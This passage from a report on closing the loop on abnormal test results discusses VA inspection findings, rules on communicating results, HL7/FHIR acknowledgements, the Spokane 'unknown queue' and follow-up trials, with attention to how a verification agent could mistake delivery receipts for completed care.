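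The PET scan went ahead the next month and suggested cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in the chest. The outside hospital faxed the report to the wrong VA facility. Four days after the scan, an assistant at the correct facility noted that the patient had attended, and faxed one request for the records, although VA guidelines called for three attempts. The assistant then closed the scan request without the records. The next day the primary care clinician co-signed a note saying that the scan was complete and that staff had asked for the records. Staff at the other facility uploaded the report about two weeks later but did not attach it to the original request, so the primary care clinician received no alert.

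Nobody acted until the patient went into hospital with vertigo late that year. Doctors then performed the bronchoscopy, more than four months after the specialist had recommended it, and diagnosed small cell lung cancer.

Closing the scan request was a false confirmation, and the VA's performance measure encouraged it. The measure tracked whether staff closed such requests within 90 days, even if they closed them without any records. Local managers told the inspectors that scheduling appointments took priority over retrieving results.

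The agreement between primary care and the lung service had not specified who should order the tests a specialist recommended. An updated version, which the inspectors saw in April 2024, makes the specialist responsible for ordering them.

Other VA facilities have left similar gaps. When inspectors visited Wichita in July 2025, the facility had no written description of each team member's role in communicating test results, according to VA OIG's *Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA Wichita Healthcare System in Kansas* (2026). Managers said staff had begun monitoring this communication a month earlier, but could not produce documents to show it. The facility has since put these roles in writing and plans to audit at least 50 outpatient charts a month. VA OIG's online list, *All Reports*, includes similar recommendations to other facilities.

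### What a click is worth to a verification agent

A verification agent could easily read the log of opened alerts, but the log is very weak evidence of follow-up. In the 2009 study, clinicians had opened the alert for 82% of the results that got follow-up and for 77% of those that did not. Finding that someone opened the alert therefore raises the chance that a given result has had follow-up only from 92.3% to 92.7%.

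An agent that closed every case with an opened alert would have wrongly closed 71 of the 92 open loops, a false-closure rate of 77%. For the laboratory alerts alone, the rate would have been about 85%, because clinicians opened more of them. Pressing staff to clear their inboxes would raise the rate further unless they also acted on more of the results.

In the Kansas case, an agent that also read the notes could still have missed the problem. It would have found a nurse's note that a bronchoscopy was being set up, a co-signed note that the PET scan was complete, and a closed request. To catch the problem, it would have had to look for the bronchoscopy order and the scan report and treat their absence as decisive.

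The Houston researchers' method is a better model. They reviewed charts and picked out 131 of 1,196 alerts, about one in nine, for a closer look, and 92 of those were real misses. An agent that performed as well would raise 39 unnecessary queries to find 92 neglected patients, which seems tolerable. It could still miss patients whose charts showed an order that nobody had carried out.

The agent would also have to decide whom to ask. Singh and colleagues recommend that every institution specify who must act on an abnormal result, and that alerts stay on the screen until the clinician signs a statement of what they have done. If an agent reminded both of the nodule patient's doctors about the second CT, each could wait for the other to order it, so the agent should name the doctor responsible for ordering the scan.

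## What do the rules on communicating results require?

Most American and British rules on test results set out who must tell whom, and how quickly. A few also make a particular clinician responsible for acting on the result. Outside mammography, hardly any require a hospital to show that the patient had the biopsy, scan or treatment that the result called for.

### Reporting critical results

The current version of the Joint Commission's goal on critical results, NPG.01.02.01, took effect in January 2026. Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), a hospital must have written procedures that define its critical results, specify who reports them and to whom, and set an acceptable time for reporting a result once it is available. The hospital must also evaluate whether staff report these results on time.

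Each hospital decides which results count as critical and how quickly they must be reported. The time limit applies only to reporting the result. If a laboratory phones a ward within ten minutes about a dangerously high potassium level, the hospital has met its target, even if nobody treats the patient until the evening.

Another goal, NPG.01.04.01, covers handoffs, in which one clinician passes a patient's care to another. When a hospital refers a patient to "internal providers", it must have a process for sharing information that gives the two sides an opportunity to talk. The nodule patient's family doctor works outside the hospital, so this goal does not cover the most important handoff in that case.

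Laboratories have a separate duty under federal law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a laboratory to "immediately alert" whoever requested a test, and anyone else responsible for using the result, when the result indicates an imminently life-threatening condition. The regulation does not define "immediately" in minutes. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, laboratories list their own alert values in their procedure manuals, which must also contain a protocol for reporting them "when appropriate".

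In practice, the alert is usually a phone call. One laboratory's manual, *Panic & Critical Result Reporting*, tells staff to call the clinician who ordered the test, or a designee, "day or night". The laboratory's duty ends with that call. The regulation covers only laboratory tests, so it would not apply to the nodule patient's CT.

### Read-back

People can mishear a result over the phone. Read-back guards against this by having the receiver repeat the result so that the caller can correct errors. For a laboratory result, it works like this:

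1. The caller identifies the patient by two details, such as full name and record number, then gives the test, the value and the unit.
2. The receiver writes all of this down.
3. The receiver reads the written note aloud.
4. The caller compares it with the result on the screen, then confirms it or corrects it and asks for another reading.
5. The caller records the receiver's name, the date and the time.

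The receiver should write the result down before reading it back. Someone who repeats the number from memory and only then writes it down can pass the check and still record it incorrectly.

*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004) found that read-back exposed errors in 29 of 822 phone calls from laboratories (3.5%). That is a useful yield for a check that takes seconds, but the study did not measure harm to patients and could not count the errors that read-back missed.

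Read-back only compares what the receiver heard with what the caller said. If someone put another patient's label on the blood tube, both people will agree on a wrong result. Laboratories need a different check for that kind of error. The procedure at one VA Pathology & Laboratory Medicine Service requires staff to verify that a critical result is valid as well as report it.

The caller may also have reached the wrong person. A nurse who isn't looking after the patient, or a doctor ten minutes from the end of a shift, can repeat every digit correctly and then fail to pass the message on. Read-back also doesn't reveal what the caller left out. If a radiologist phones to say that the patient with the nodule has no clot, but forgets to mention the nodule, the doctor will read back "no clot" and the radiologist will confirm it.

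A completed read-back is still better evidence than a click on an alert because it shows that a named person had the right information at a known time, though not what that person did next.

### Findings that are not emergencies

The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* recommends more than a routine written report when a finding needs urgent treatment, when a new reading differs from an earlier one in a way that could harm the patient, or when a finding is not urgent but could do serious harm over time if nobody acts. The last case can include a nodule that might be an early cancer, though the radiologist has to make that judgement. In all three cases, the radiologist should contact the treating clinician by a method likely to reach them in time, and document having done so. The college offers this as guidance, not as a legal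 standard.

The US government's SAFER guides are checklists that hospitals and practices use to assess the safety of their electronic records. The 2025 set includes a guide to test result reporting and follow-up. The Joint Commission's 2019 bulletin took much of its advice from the 2016 edition of that guide, including having back-up procedures for handoffs, telling patients verbally about life-threatening results, and escalating abnormal results that nobody acknowledges in time. Escalating only unacknowledged results would have missed most of the failures in the 2009 Houston study, because clinicians had opened those alerts.

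Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, requires many clinicians to assess themselves each year using another SAFER guide, which covers high-priority practices. According to Healthmonix's *High Priority Practices Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience (SAFER) Guide*, a vendor's summary of the measure, clinicians must attest "Yes" to having done the assessment. They can truthfully answer "Yes" whatever the assessment found. Hospitals make a similar attestation covering all the SAFER guides.

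*Laboratory and Diagnostic Test Tracking in Ambulatory Practice*, written by Faber for the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, gives more practical advice. Besides recommending the 2025 test results guide, it advises practices to arrange for testing centres to phone them about significant incidental findings as well as critical results. It also advises them to check that every page of a report has arrived, which might have exposed the missing page two in the teacher's mammogram case. Faber also recommends software that matches orders with completed results, but this would not have helped the nodule patient if nobody had ordered the second CT.

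In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for the communication of radiological reports and fail-safe alert notification* (2016) makes the doctor who requested a scan, together with their team, responsible for reading the report and acting on it. The radiologist must flag reports that need an alert, and the hospital must provide a reliable system for delivering them. In 2019, HSIB, which had no power to make hospitals change, recommended that the medical colleges agree on which findings should trigger an alert. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges published national recommendations in 2022.

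The British standard covers acting on results, which the Joint Commission's goal does not. But making the requesting team responsible would not have settled the case of the woman with the 45 mm shadow, because the emergency consultant did read the report and pass it on.

### Deadlines for telling patients

The VA has unusually specific rules on telling patients their test results. Its Directive 1088(1) requires the clinician who ordered a test, or a designee, to tell the patient within 7 calendar days if the result needs action and within 14 days if it does not. The directive dates from July 2023 and is due for renewal in July 2028, according to the VHA's policy list, *Directives*.

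The deadlines date from a 2015 policy. Meyer, Scott and Singh (2022), in *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients*, used chart reviews from all 141 VA facilities to measure how often staff met the deadlines between October 2018 and September 2019. Staff communicated 70.8% of 8,372 abnormal results to patients on time, with rates ranging from 45.5% to 93.9% across facilities. The rate was 85.2% for abnormal chest X-rays, 73.6% for abnormal chest CTs and 61.8% for abnormal bone density scans.

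The reviewers accepted a documented visit, call, secure message or letter. In a separate survey of about 213,000 patients, 69.8% said their clinician's office always gave them their results, and 8.2% said it never did. Facilities whose charts showed better communication tended to have patients who reported better communication, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.30), so the charts accounted for about 9% of the variation between facilities in patients' answers. The survey asked about six months of tests and the charts covered single results, which probably explains some of the mismatch. Still, a note that staff told a patient the result does not reliably show that the patient would report being told.

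Letters can also be slow. VA OIG's *Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA New Mexico Healthcare System in Albuquerque* (2026) describes staff who generate result letters automatically, then review, sign and mail them within three to five business days. A letter mailed on the fifth business day goes out about a week after the result, takes more time to arrive, and may not reach the patient if the address is wrong.

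The Albuquerque inspectors also found that some services had no written workflow for communicating results, and that the facility's policy did not cover how to assign a stand-in when a clinician was away or had left. Managers said clinicians did have stand-ins but could not document the process for assigning them. They revised the policy in May 2026, and VA OIG closed its recommendation before publishing the report. The recommendation covered only written procedures, so VA OIG could close it without evidence that more patients were hearing about their results. In another inspection that year, VA OIG found that a facility lacked the compliance-monitoring procedures that the directive requires.

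A facility can have a high compliance rate under the directive and still have a large backlog of open alerts. *Closing the Loop*, a conference summary from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers, describes a project at the Birmingham VA that raised compliance from 76% to 94% by late 2024. Over the same period, open alerts fell from 578,000 to 158,000. The compliance rate does not show how many of the remaining alerts concerned results that still needed action.

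The directive also requires clinicians who order tests to initiate "timely and appropriate clinical actions and follow up", as quoted in VA OIG's report on the Kansas lung cancer case. The measure that Meyer and colleagues analysed covers only whether and when staff told the patient, so a facility could score 100% on it while patients waited for treatment.

The Kansas inspectors found a similar gap between policy and measurement in care that the VA buys from outside hospitals. VA guidance requires staff to keep seeking a patient's records even after they close the request, but the VA did not monitor how many requests staff had closed without records. Outside hospitals also had no established process for reporting an urgent, though not immediately life-threatening, result directly to the VA clinician who ordered the test. The inspectors made a recommendation to the head of the VA's health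 service about how outside results are communicated, and the acting head agreed in principle.

### Immediate release to patients

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, and the regulations under it restrict clinicians and hospitals from blocking access to electronic health information. Faber explains that, in practice, patients can see most results in their online portal as soon as the clinician receives them. In 2024 the government finalised financial penalties in Medicare for clinicians who block information. The law doesn't require a clinician to explain the result or check that the patient has read it.

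Most patients with access to a portal look at their results. *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* covers 294,799 patients who received about 3.2 million results through Vanderbilt University Medical Center's portal between January 2020 and April 2021. About 90% of the patients opened at least one result, and together they opened 83% of the results. Nearly 29,000 patients opened none, and about 560,000 results went unopened.

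These figures leave out people who don't use the portal. The Joint Commission reported in 2019 that fewer than a third of patients accessed their portals, and that half of those who did received no explanation of their results or help interpreting them. Some patients are uncomfortable with portals or don't know how to use them. Others can't get online, and staff at the Albuquerque facility told inspectors that nearby rural areas lacked internet and mobile phone service. National surveys have found lower portal use among people with less education and lower incomes.

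Vanderbilt began releasing results immediately in January 2021. Among the kinds of results it had previously delayed, the share seen by patients before clinicians rose from 10.4% to 40.3%. The portal could show those results as "viewed" before any clinician had looked at them. The median number of messages patients sent per day soon after seeing such results also rose, from 77.5 to 146. These messages may have prompted some follow-up that would otherwise not have happened, but they also gave clinicians more to read.

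A "viewed" entry shows that someone, possibly a relative, opened the report through the patient's account. The nodule patient might feel relieved to read that there is no clot and stop before the sentence about the nodule. Even a patient who reads and understands that sentence usually needs a clinician to order the second CT. Faber and the Joint Commission advise clinicians to contact patients directly about abnormal results, and Faber recommends a certified letter if other attempts fail.

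### The nodule patient under each rule

Suppose the nodule patient never has the second CT, and nobody has made a considered decision to skip it. The hospital would still comply with most of these rules and guidelines, if all of them applied to it.

| Rule or guidance | Last step it covers | Position without the second CT |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission goal on critical results | Someone reports the result | Met, since the nodule would not normally count as critical |
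| Federal laboratory rule | The laboratory alerts the requester | Does not apply to scans |
| American College of Radiology guidance | The radiologist reaches the clinician and documents it | Met by a phone call and a note |
| SAFER advice on escalation | Someone acknowledges the result | Met once a doctor acknowledges the report |
| Cures Act | The patient can see the report | Met on release to the portal |
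| VA directive, telling the patient | Staff tell the patient within 7 days | Met by a prompt letter |
| VA directive, acting on the result | The ordering clinician starts follow-up | Not met if nobody ordered the CT, but arguably met if the order lapsed |
| Royal College of Radiologists standards | The requesting team acts on the report | Not met if the team did nothing, but unclear if it passed the report on |

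The rules on reporting results and telling patients about them all have short deadlines. The phone call, the acknowledgement, the portal release and the letter could happen within a week of the report, while the second CT isn't due for three months. A verification agent that checked only for compliance with these rules could therefore close the case nearly three months before anyone could know whether the patient had the scan.

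Federal mammography rules go further by requiring breast imaging facilities to collect data on what happened after every positive mammogram and compare any biopsy results with the radiologist's reading. A biopsy result exists only if someone did the biopsy, so this audit can provide evidence that follow-up was completed, which a phone log or letter cannot. No comparable federal rule covers a lung nodule found by accident in an emergency department.

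## How do hospital computers confirm delivery, and how do orders and results go missing?

When one hospital computer sends another a test result, the receiving computer replies with an acknowledgement. This shows that the result has arrived or, at best, that software has processed it. The exchange is automatic, so it can succeed before any clinician has seen the result. Orders often travel between systems in the same way, and losing the order for a follow-up scan can harm a patient as much as losing the report that showed the need for it.

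### From the radiology system to the health record

Laboratories, radiology departments and wards often run separate software, and an interface carries messages between them. Many of these messages follow version 2 of a standard from Health Level Seven (HL7), an organisation that sets formats for health data. IHE's *Results Distribution (RD)* (2019) describes the route for a radiology report. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes detailed instructions, called profiles, for applying such standards consistently. The nodule patient's report would travel like this:

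1. The radiologist signs the report, which gives it the status "final".
2. The reporting software puts the text into an HL7 message and sends it to a report manager, a program that distributes reports.
3. The report manager forwards the message to the health record, and to any other system that needs it, such as a cancer registry.
4. The health record stores the report and may add an entry that a doctor can click to read it.

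An acknowledgement from the report manager confirms only the transfer in step 2, so the radiology system could receive one even if step 3 failed. HL7's *Control* (2019), the chapter of version 2.9 that sets the general rules for messages, also distinguishes two kinds of reply.

| Reply | What has happened | What the sender still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Accept acknowledgement | The receiving system has stored the message safely, so the sender need not send it again | Whether the software could process the message |
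| Application acknowledgement | The receiving software has processed the message and returned a status | Whether anyone has seen the result |

The application acknowledgement is optional. Either reply can also be negative, with separate codes for an error and a rejection. Health Intersections' *Understanding v2 Acknowledgements* (2014), a blog post for developers, says nobody has clearly defined the difference, so the code alone is a poor guide to what went wrong.

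A computer can report an order as "processed" before it has dealt with it. In the original form of acknowledgement, which the two replies above replaced, HL7 wanted confirmation that the receiving software had dealt with the data as well as received it. But it let a laboratory's computer acknowledge an order that was still waiting in an input queue, provided that the hospital maintained the queue as carefully as the database. HL7 also sets no requirements for what the recipient does next, and warns that neither side can expect a message to persist after the acknowledgement. If the receiving system later loses an order, the sender may no longer have the original message.

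A result message may not contain a result. Mount Sinai wanted to send one when a scan failed, for example because the patient moved or could not stay in the MRI scanner, and IHE's profile allowed this. Software that checked only for a result message sent after the date of the nodule patient's second CT could therefore find one even if there was no usable scan.

### Orders, reports and tasks in FHIR

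HL7's newer standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), divides a record into linked units called resources. An order is a ServiceRequest, and a report is a DiagnosticReport, which can link back to its order. A Task describes work that someone has to do, and can name an owner, link to the order and have a status such as "requested" or "completed". A program can follow these links instead of guessing from dates and titles which report belongs to which order. However, a "completed" status can be wrong, because it only records what a person or program entered.

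IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report (IDR)* (2026), a draft published for comment in March, would make the nodule much easier to track. The radiologist's software would encode the recommendation as a draft order for a second CT, and the treating doctor could fill in the details and activate it. The radiologist could also attach a flag to the nodule, which would stay active until someone dealt with the finding. IHE expects "agentic tools" to be among the software that uses these entries.

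An agent could still misread these records. If a report recommends one of three procedures, depending on the patient's circumstances, the draft format can't yet express that condition in a form that software can act on. All three procedures would therefore appear as draft orders, and the doctor would activate one or none. An agent would chase patients for tests they didn't need if it treated every draft as necessary, and would close cases before anyone had ordered a test if it treated drafts as placed orders. Some departments also file a copy of the same report under each order it covers, for billing reasons, so two reports don't necessarily mean two scans.

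Radiologists choose which findings to flag, and IHE cautions that action may be needed even without a flag. The draft rules also let someone make a flag inactive without linking it to the scan or decision that resolved it.

### When a report changes

The version of a report matters as much as its delivery. If a system had stored the first reading of the nodule patient's CT but never received the final report, it would hold a genuine report that didn't mention the nodule.

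Radiologists also change reports after signing them. In IHE's results profile, the software then resends the whole report with the status "amended", so that recipients don't have to combine the old text with the changes. But under the profile, each hospital decides which systems should receive the new version. FHIR has finer categories. "Amended" covers any change to a final report, "corrected" means the change fixes an error, and "appended" means the radiologist has added material without altering the rest.

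These labels help only if the change reaches every copy. IHE lists this as an unsolved problem for patients who transfer between hospitals, because a preliminary report may travel with the patient while the first hospital later finalises or amends its own copy. The addenda section of the 2026 draft is still empty. An agent therefore needs to record which version of a report it read and check for a newer one, particularly because staff may not read a change that arrives after they have closed the case.

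### IHE's unfinished follow-up profile

IHE has also tried to standardise the follow-up itself. Cook's *Critical Finding Follow-up and Communication* proposed a profile based on a scenario much like the nodule case. A man has a chest CT after a minor car accident, and the radiologist finds a 7 mm nodule and recommends another CT in six months. The emergency doctor and the patient both hear about the nodule, but the discharge papers don't mention it. Two years later the man coughs up blood and learns that he has inoperable lung cancer.

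Cook wanted the record to send increasingly insistent reminders until a clinician closed the case or the result of the recommended test appeared. A clinician could close it by certifying that the patient had already had the test or did not need it.

The project became known as FUNC, for follow-up of non-critical actionable findings, which need attention within days to months. *Follow-up of Non Critical Actionable Findings*, by Sippel Schmidt, Langer and colleagues, lists the four messages in the design by 2018, which were for starting a follow-up plan, sending an alert, acknowledging the alert and closing the plan. Keeping acknowledgement separate from closure is valuable because a doctor could confirm receipt of the nodule alert without stopping the reminders. The design also covered cases where a clinician rejects the recommendation or a plan expires.

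At the University of Pennsylvania, 14% of abdominal imaging exams led to a recommendation for follow-up imaging of this kind. Doctors outside the system ordered about one in five abdominal exams, so Sippel Schmidt and colleagues estimated that roughly 3% of exams produced a finding that had to reach an outside doctor.

The draft was about 100 pages long in 2018 and still incomplete. As a minimum, the group proposed defining how the finding gets from radiology to the health record, but not how it then reaches the clinician. They compared this to certified mail, where the sender gets a signature for the envelope. Even the full version would have excluded unaffiliated facilities, so it might not have reached the nodule patient's family doctor. As of 2026, IHE's list of published profiles, *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, does not include FUNC. Hospitals that want these functions have to build or buy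 their own, as Pennsylvania did with a system that searched reports for recommendations and checked the record to see whether they had been completed.

### The end-to-end argument

In 1984, the computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark explained why delivery receipts are unsatisfactory. They argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions depend on what happens at the two ends of a system, and that only a check involving those ends can guarantee them.

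Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk, a network carries it in pieces, and B writes it to another disk. A disk may misread the file, a program may copy it badly, the network may drop a piece, or either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. It is safer for B to read the saved copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and send it to A. If it matches the checksum of the original, the transfer is complete; otherwise, A can try again.

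The paper describes a real failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The network there checked data each time it passed between gateways, the computers that linked local networks, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while a gateway was storing it. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes and gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

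Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt for every message it delivered, but application programs found little use for them. A sender needs to know whether the recipient acted on the message, and only the receiving application can report that.

For the nodule patient, the equivalent of "I did it" is a second set of chest images in the radiology system, dated about three months after the first. This is end-state evidence, meaning a record that the needed action took place, made by the system where it happened. The equivalent of "I didn't" might be a doctor's note that the patient declined the scan. The interface acknowledgements and a clinician's click on an alert both come from the middle of the process.

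The result of applying the end-to-end argument depends on which endpoints one chooses. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) calls the argument a guideline and advises care in identifying the endpoints, in a passage reproduced in a UT Austin (2025) course handout. A hospital that treats its health record as the endpoint counts a stored report as success, but if the purpose is to find out whether the nodule is growing, the endpoint is the second scan.

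A computer can detect a bad file copy and repeat it in moments, but a check for the second CT can't succeed for three months, and a repeat attempt after that may come too late. Checks along the way are therefore more useful in medicine than in file transfer, because they can reveal a lost order while there is still time to replace it.

They also leave fewer failures for the final check to catch. If a network loses one message in 100, a file that takes 100 messages will arrive intact only about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If each of the nine steps from the first order to the second scan worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 91% of patients would get through all of them. Raising each step to 99.9% would increase this to about 99%. The remaining patients, roughly 1 in 110, would still need someone to notice that their scan was missing.

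### The unknown queue

At the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center, a US veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, a new record system could report success before an order reached anyone. The hospital switched to the system, made by Cerner (now part of Oracle), on 24 October 2020. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, according to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). They included 8,531 requests for radiology and 2,512 for other services, such as clinic appointments and heart tracings.

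The cause was a mismatch between orders and locations. Clinicians had to choose a location for each order from a drop-down list. Each type of order worked only with the locations that Cerner had matched to it, but the list also showed locations without a match. If a clinician chose one of those, the software accepted the signature, indicated that the order had gone through, and put it in a holding area called the unknown queue. The clinic or department that was supposed to provide the care did not receive the order.

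If the nodule patient's doctor had ordered the second CT this way, the chart would have shown a signed order that looked valid, but the radiology department would have had nothing to schedule. An agent that accepted a signed order as proof of follow-up would have closed the case. The confirmation in Spokane was false, whereas every record in the English case of the woman with the lung shadow was accurate but incomplete.

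Neither the clinician nor the receiving department had an obvious reason to look for a problem, because the order had appeared to go through and the department didn't know to expect it. Hospital staff could not see the queue directly, though some radiology staff could find unprocessed imaging orders in a "virtual room". A Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list, and the VA could not produce its own until March 2022. VA safety staff rated the problem as major in severity, frequent and "very difficult to detect".

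The first warning came from patients who asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the lost orders four days after the switch, and the next day Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 of them, left over from the manual transfer of radiology orders out of the old system. Patients can't give this warning if they don't know they are due a scan or if they assume that a long wait is normal.

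Staff had to cancel and re-enter each order. In June 2021 the VA also began a clinical review of 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians. The first stage took more than 400 hours. The reviewers identified 149 adverse events, about one for every nine orders they assessed.

| Harm | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A homeless patient at risk of suicide did not get a psychiatric appointment due in four weeks. Two weeks after that date, he called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and went into hospital. |
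| Moderate | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never received compression stockings and later needed urgent care. |
| Minor | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment. |

The word "minor" may understate some of the harm. A doctor diagnosed the diabetes patient with kidney disease caused by diabetes shortly before the delayed appointment. The record can't show whether earlier treatment would have prevented it. VA OIG relied on the VA's own assessments and did not verify the data independently.

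The VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, disputed the count, arguing that the radiology orders should not count as unfilled because they were for walk-in patients and clinicians had entered them by mistake. He wrote that the other 2,512 orders had built up during six weeks when staff did not tend to the queue and Cerner did not remind them. VA OIG replied that staff had to check every radiology order regardless. Even on Remy's count, about 2,500 orders went missing, and the people who had placed them got no warning.

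Remy also described the queue as a safety net that had worked as designed, which is partly right. Software needs somewhere to put orders it can't deliver, and hospital leaders in the region wanted to keep the queue once they could monitor it. The fault lay in hiding the queue while telling clinicians that their orders had succeeded. The VA's older record system had not let clinicians sign an invalid order and had alerted them at once, so a safer design already existed. Cerner's customers had described problems with the queue on a help forum as early as 2014. Cerner produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader told the inspectors that he or she had not known about it before the switch.

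Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022, but orders still reached the queue. On 23 June 2022 the VA told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had counted 522 that morning. Case (2022) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that the 522 orders came from all six VA centres then using the system, while Remy's written reply gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone. The two numbers could therefore both be right, but a manager who saw only the smaller one would not have known about most of the waiting orders.

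VA OIG recommended that the VA investigate why Cerner failed to disclose the queue, and that it evaluate the technology and the attempted fixes. Its online summary of the report lists the disclosure recommendation as closed without implementation in September 2022, and the technology recommendation as closed and implemented in February 2023.

### Letters that never arrive

Letters can go missing in much the same way. In 2023 Newcastle Hospitals, in the north-east of England, discovered electronic letters that had never been sent. A doctor who finds a finished letter in the record may reasonably assume that the hospital sent it, and a family doctor who isn't expecting a letter won't ask where it is. At the hospital that treated the woman with the lung shadow, nothing in the saved letter showed that neither doctor had received it.

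A letter can also go to the wrong address. When the Spokane hospital changed systems, outdated military data overwrote some veterans' names, addresses and telephone numbers. According to Case, this delayed medicines sent by post. It could also misdirect a letter about a test result, which a log of outgoing post would still show as sent. For the nodule patient, a reply from the family doctor would be better evidence that the letter had arrived. An order for the second CT would be better still, if the radiology department had received the order.

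## What gets follow-up completed, and what has AI added?

Contacting patients directly gets more overdue follow-up done, while an extra reminder in the electronic record does little. Hospitals have used AI mainly to find results that need action, and it finds far more than older methods do. There is much less evidence that patients with those results go on to have the scan or procedure they need.

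### Reminders, letters and phone calls

*A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, 2023) reports mFOCUS, a randomised trial of several follow-up methods that did not use AI agents, at 44 American primary care practices. The trial enrolled 11,980 patients between August 2020 and December 2021. Each had an abnormal result from screening for bowel, cervical, breast or lung cancer, and software had listed each as overdue for the next step. More than two-thirds of the results came from bowel screening and only 134 from lung screening, so the trial provides little evidence about lung nodules.

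The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of four approaches. The first was usual care. The second added a reminder that staff and patients could see whenever they opened the electronic record. The third also added a letter to patients still overdue after two weeks and a phone call from staff to those still overdue after four. The fourth added another call, four weeks later, from a patient navigator, who asked about obstacles such as transport, housing or caring for relatives and pointed patients to local services.

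| Approach | Patients | Completed within 120 days | Completed within 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2,702 | 22.9% | 34.1% |
| Electronic reminders | 3,254 | 22.7% | 34.7% |
| Reminders, letters and calls | 2,569 | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| Reminders, letters, calls and navigation | 3,455 | 31.4% | 43.8% |

The percentages are adjusted for differences between the groups. Electronic reminders alone made no detectable difference. Adding letters and calls raised completion at 120 days by about 8 percentage points, or roughly one more completed follow-up for every 12 patients. Navigation added almost nothing further. But only 9% of patients in that group discussed their obstacles with a navigator, so more intensive help might work better.

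Even in the group that received letters, calls and navigation, more than two-thirds of patients had not completed follow-up after 120 days, and more than half had not after 240. The pandemic, which lasted throughout the trial, probably lowered completion rates. The calls showed no clear benefit for abnormal mammograms or for high-risk results, perhaps because practices were already contacting those patients.

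The trial's software removed a reminder only when it found the recommended test or procedure in the record, not when someone opened the reminder. This is a sound rule, but the software often misread the record. A manual chart review found that 3,800 of the 11,980 patients, nearly a third, should not have been in the trial. Some had already had their follow-up, and others had a previous cancer or had left the practice. An agent working from the same records would phone many people about tests they had already had or did not need.

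Without those 3,800 patients, completion at 240 days was 52.2% with navigation and 35.9% under usual care. This comparison is less reliable than the original because the review excluded 39% of the navigation group but only 28% to 30% of each of the other groups. The remaining groups may no longer have been similar.

### Emails about results pending at discharge

Telling doctors about a result can greatly increase their awareness of it without much increasing follow-up. Dalal, Schaffer and Gershanik (2018), in *The impact of automated notification on follow-up of actionable tests*, tested a system that emailed both the discharging hospital doctor and the patient's primary care doctor when a result pending at discharge became available.

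In a survey, hospital doctors knew about the results of 76% of patients when the system sent emails, compared with 38% when it didn't. But when independent physicians reviewed the charts, they found a documented response to 60.7% of the results that called for action with the emails and 56.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p=0.82).

When doctors responded, the emails did cut the median response time from 14 days to 9. They may also have helped patients whose primary care doctor belonged to the hospital's own network. In that subgroup, doctors documented a response to 70% of results with the emails and 50% without. If the difference is real, patients whose primary care doctor works outside the network, like the nodule patient, would be less likely to benefit.

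### Staff who work through a list

Besides sending reminders, some hospitals employ people to follow up on each overdue patient. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston began building two such safety nets in 2017, one for overdue colonoscopies and one for lung nodules, after a patient suffered serious, preventable harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Ambulatory Safety Nets to Reduce Missed and Delayed Diagnoses of Cancer* (2023) describes how they worked. For colonoscopies, the hospital sent each patient up to two letters or portal messages, and then a navigator phoned. For lung nodules, navigators emailed the primary care doctor to ask whether the patient needed another CT, and sent up to three monthly reminders.

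The hospital reported success rates of 44% for the colon programme and 56.9% for the lung programme. Both figures include patients who had only an appointment, so the share who had the test was lower.

| Month | Colonoscopies booked | Colonoscopies completed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 12 | 7 |
| August 2018 | 43 | 22 |
| March 2019 | 113 | 84 |

The number of completed colonoscopies grew twelvefold as the hospital added phone calls and expanded the programme. But between a quarter and a half of the bookings in these months did not lead to a completed procedure. A verification agent that treated a booking as proof of follow-up would have wrongly closed up to 29 cases in March 2019 alone, or fewer if some of those patients came in later. There was no comparison group, so some patients might have had a colonoscopy anyway.

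The lists were harder to build than the team had expected because the records often lacked facts it needed, such as risk factors known only to the family doctor. If a radiologist recommended another scan without giving a date, nobody could say when it became overdue. Checking the lists against patients' charts took close to six months. An AI agent would face the same gaps and would need a person it could ask about them.

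Parkland Health in Dallas built its programme after a case much like the nodule example. In 2013, a chest CT of a 58-year-old emergency patient showed a lung finding that needed another look in three months. Nobody told his primary care doctor, even though the patient had several later contacts with the health system. He returned after 18 months with widespread cancer and died within two months. Parkland Health's *Identifying and Preventing Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis* (2024), an application for a patient safety award, describes the hospital's response.

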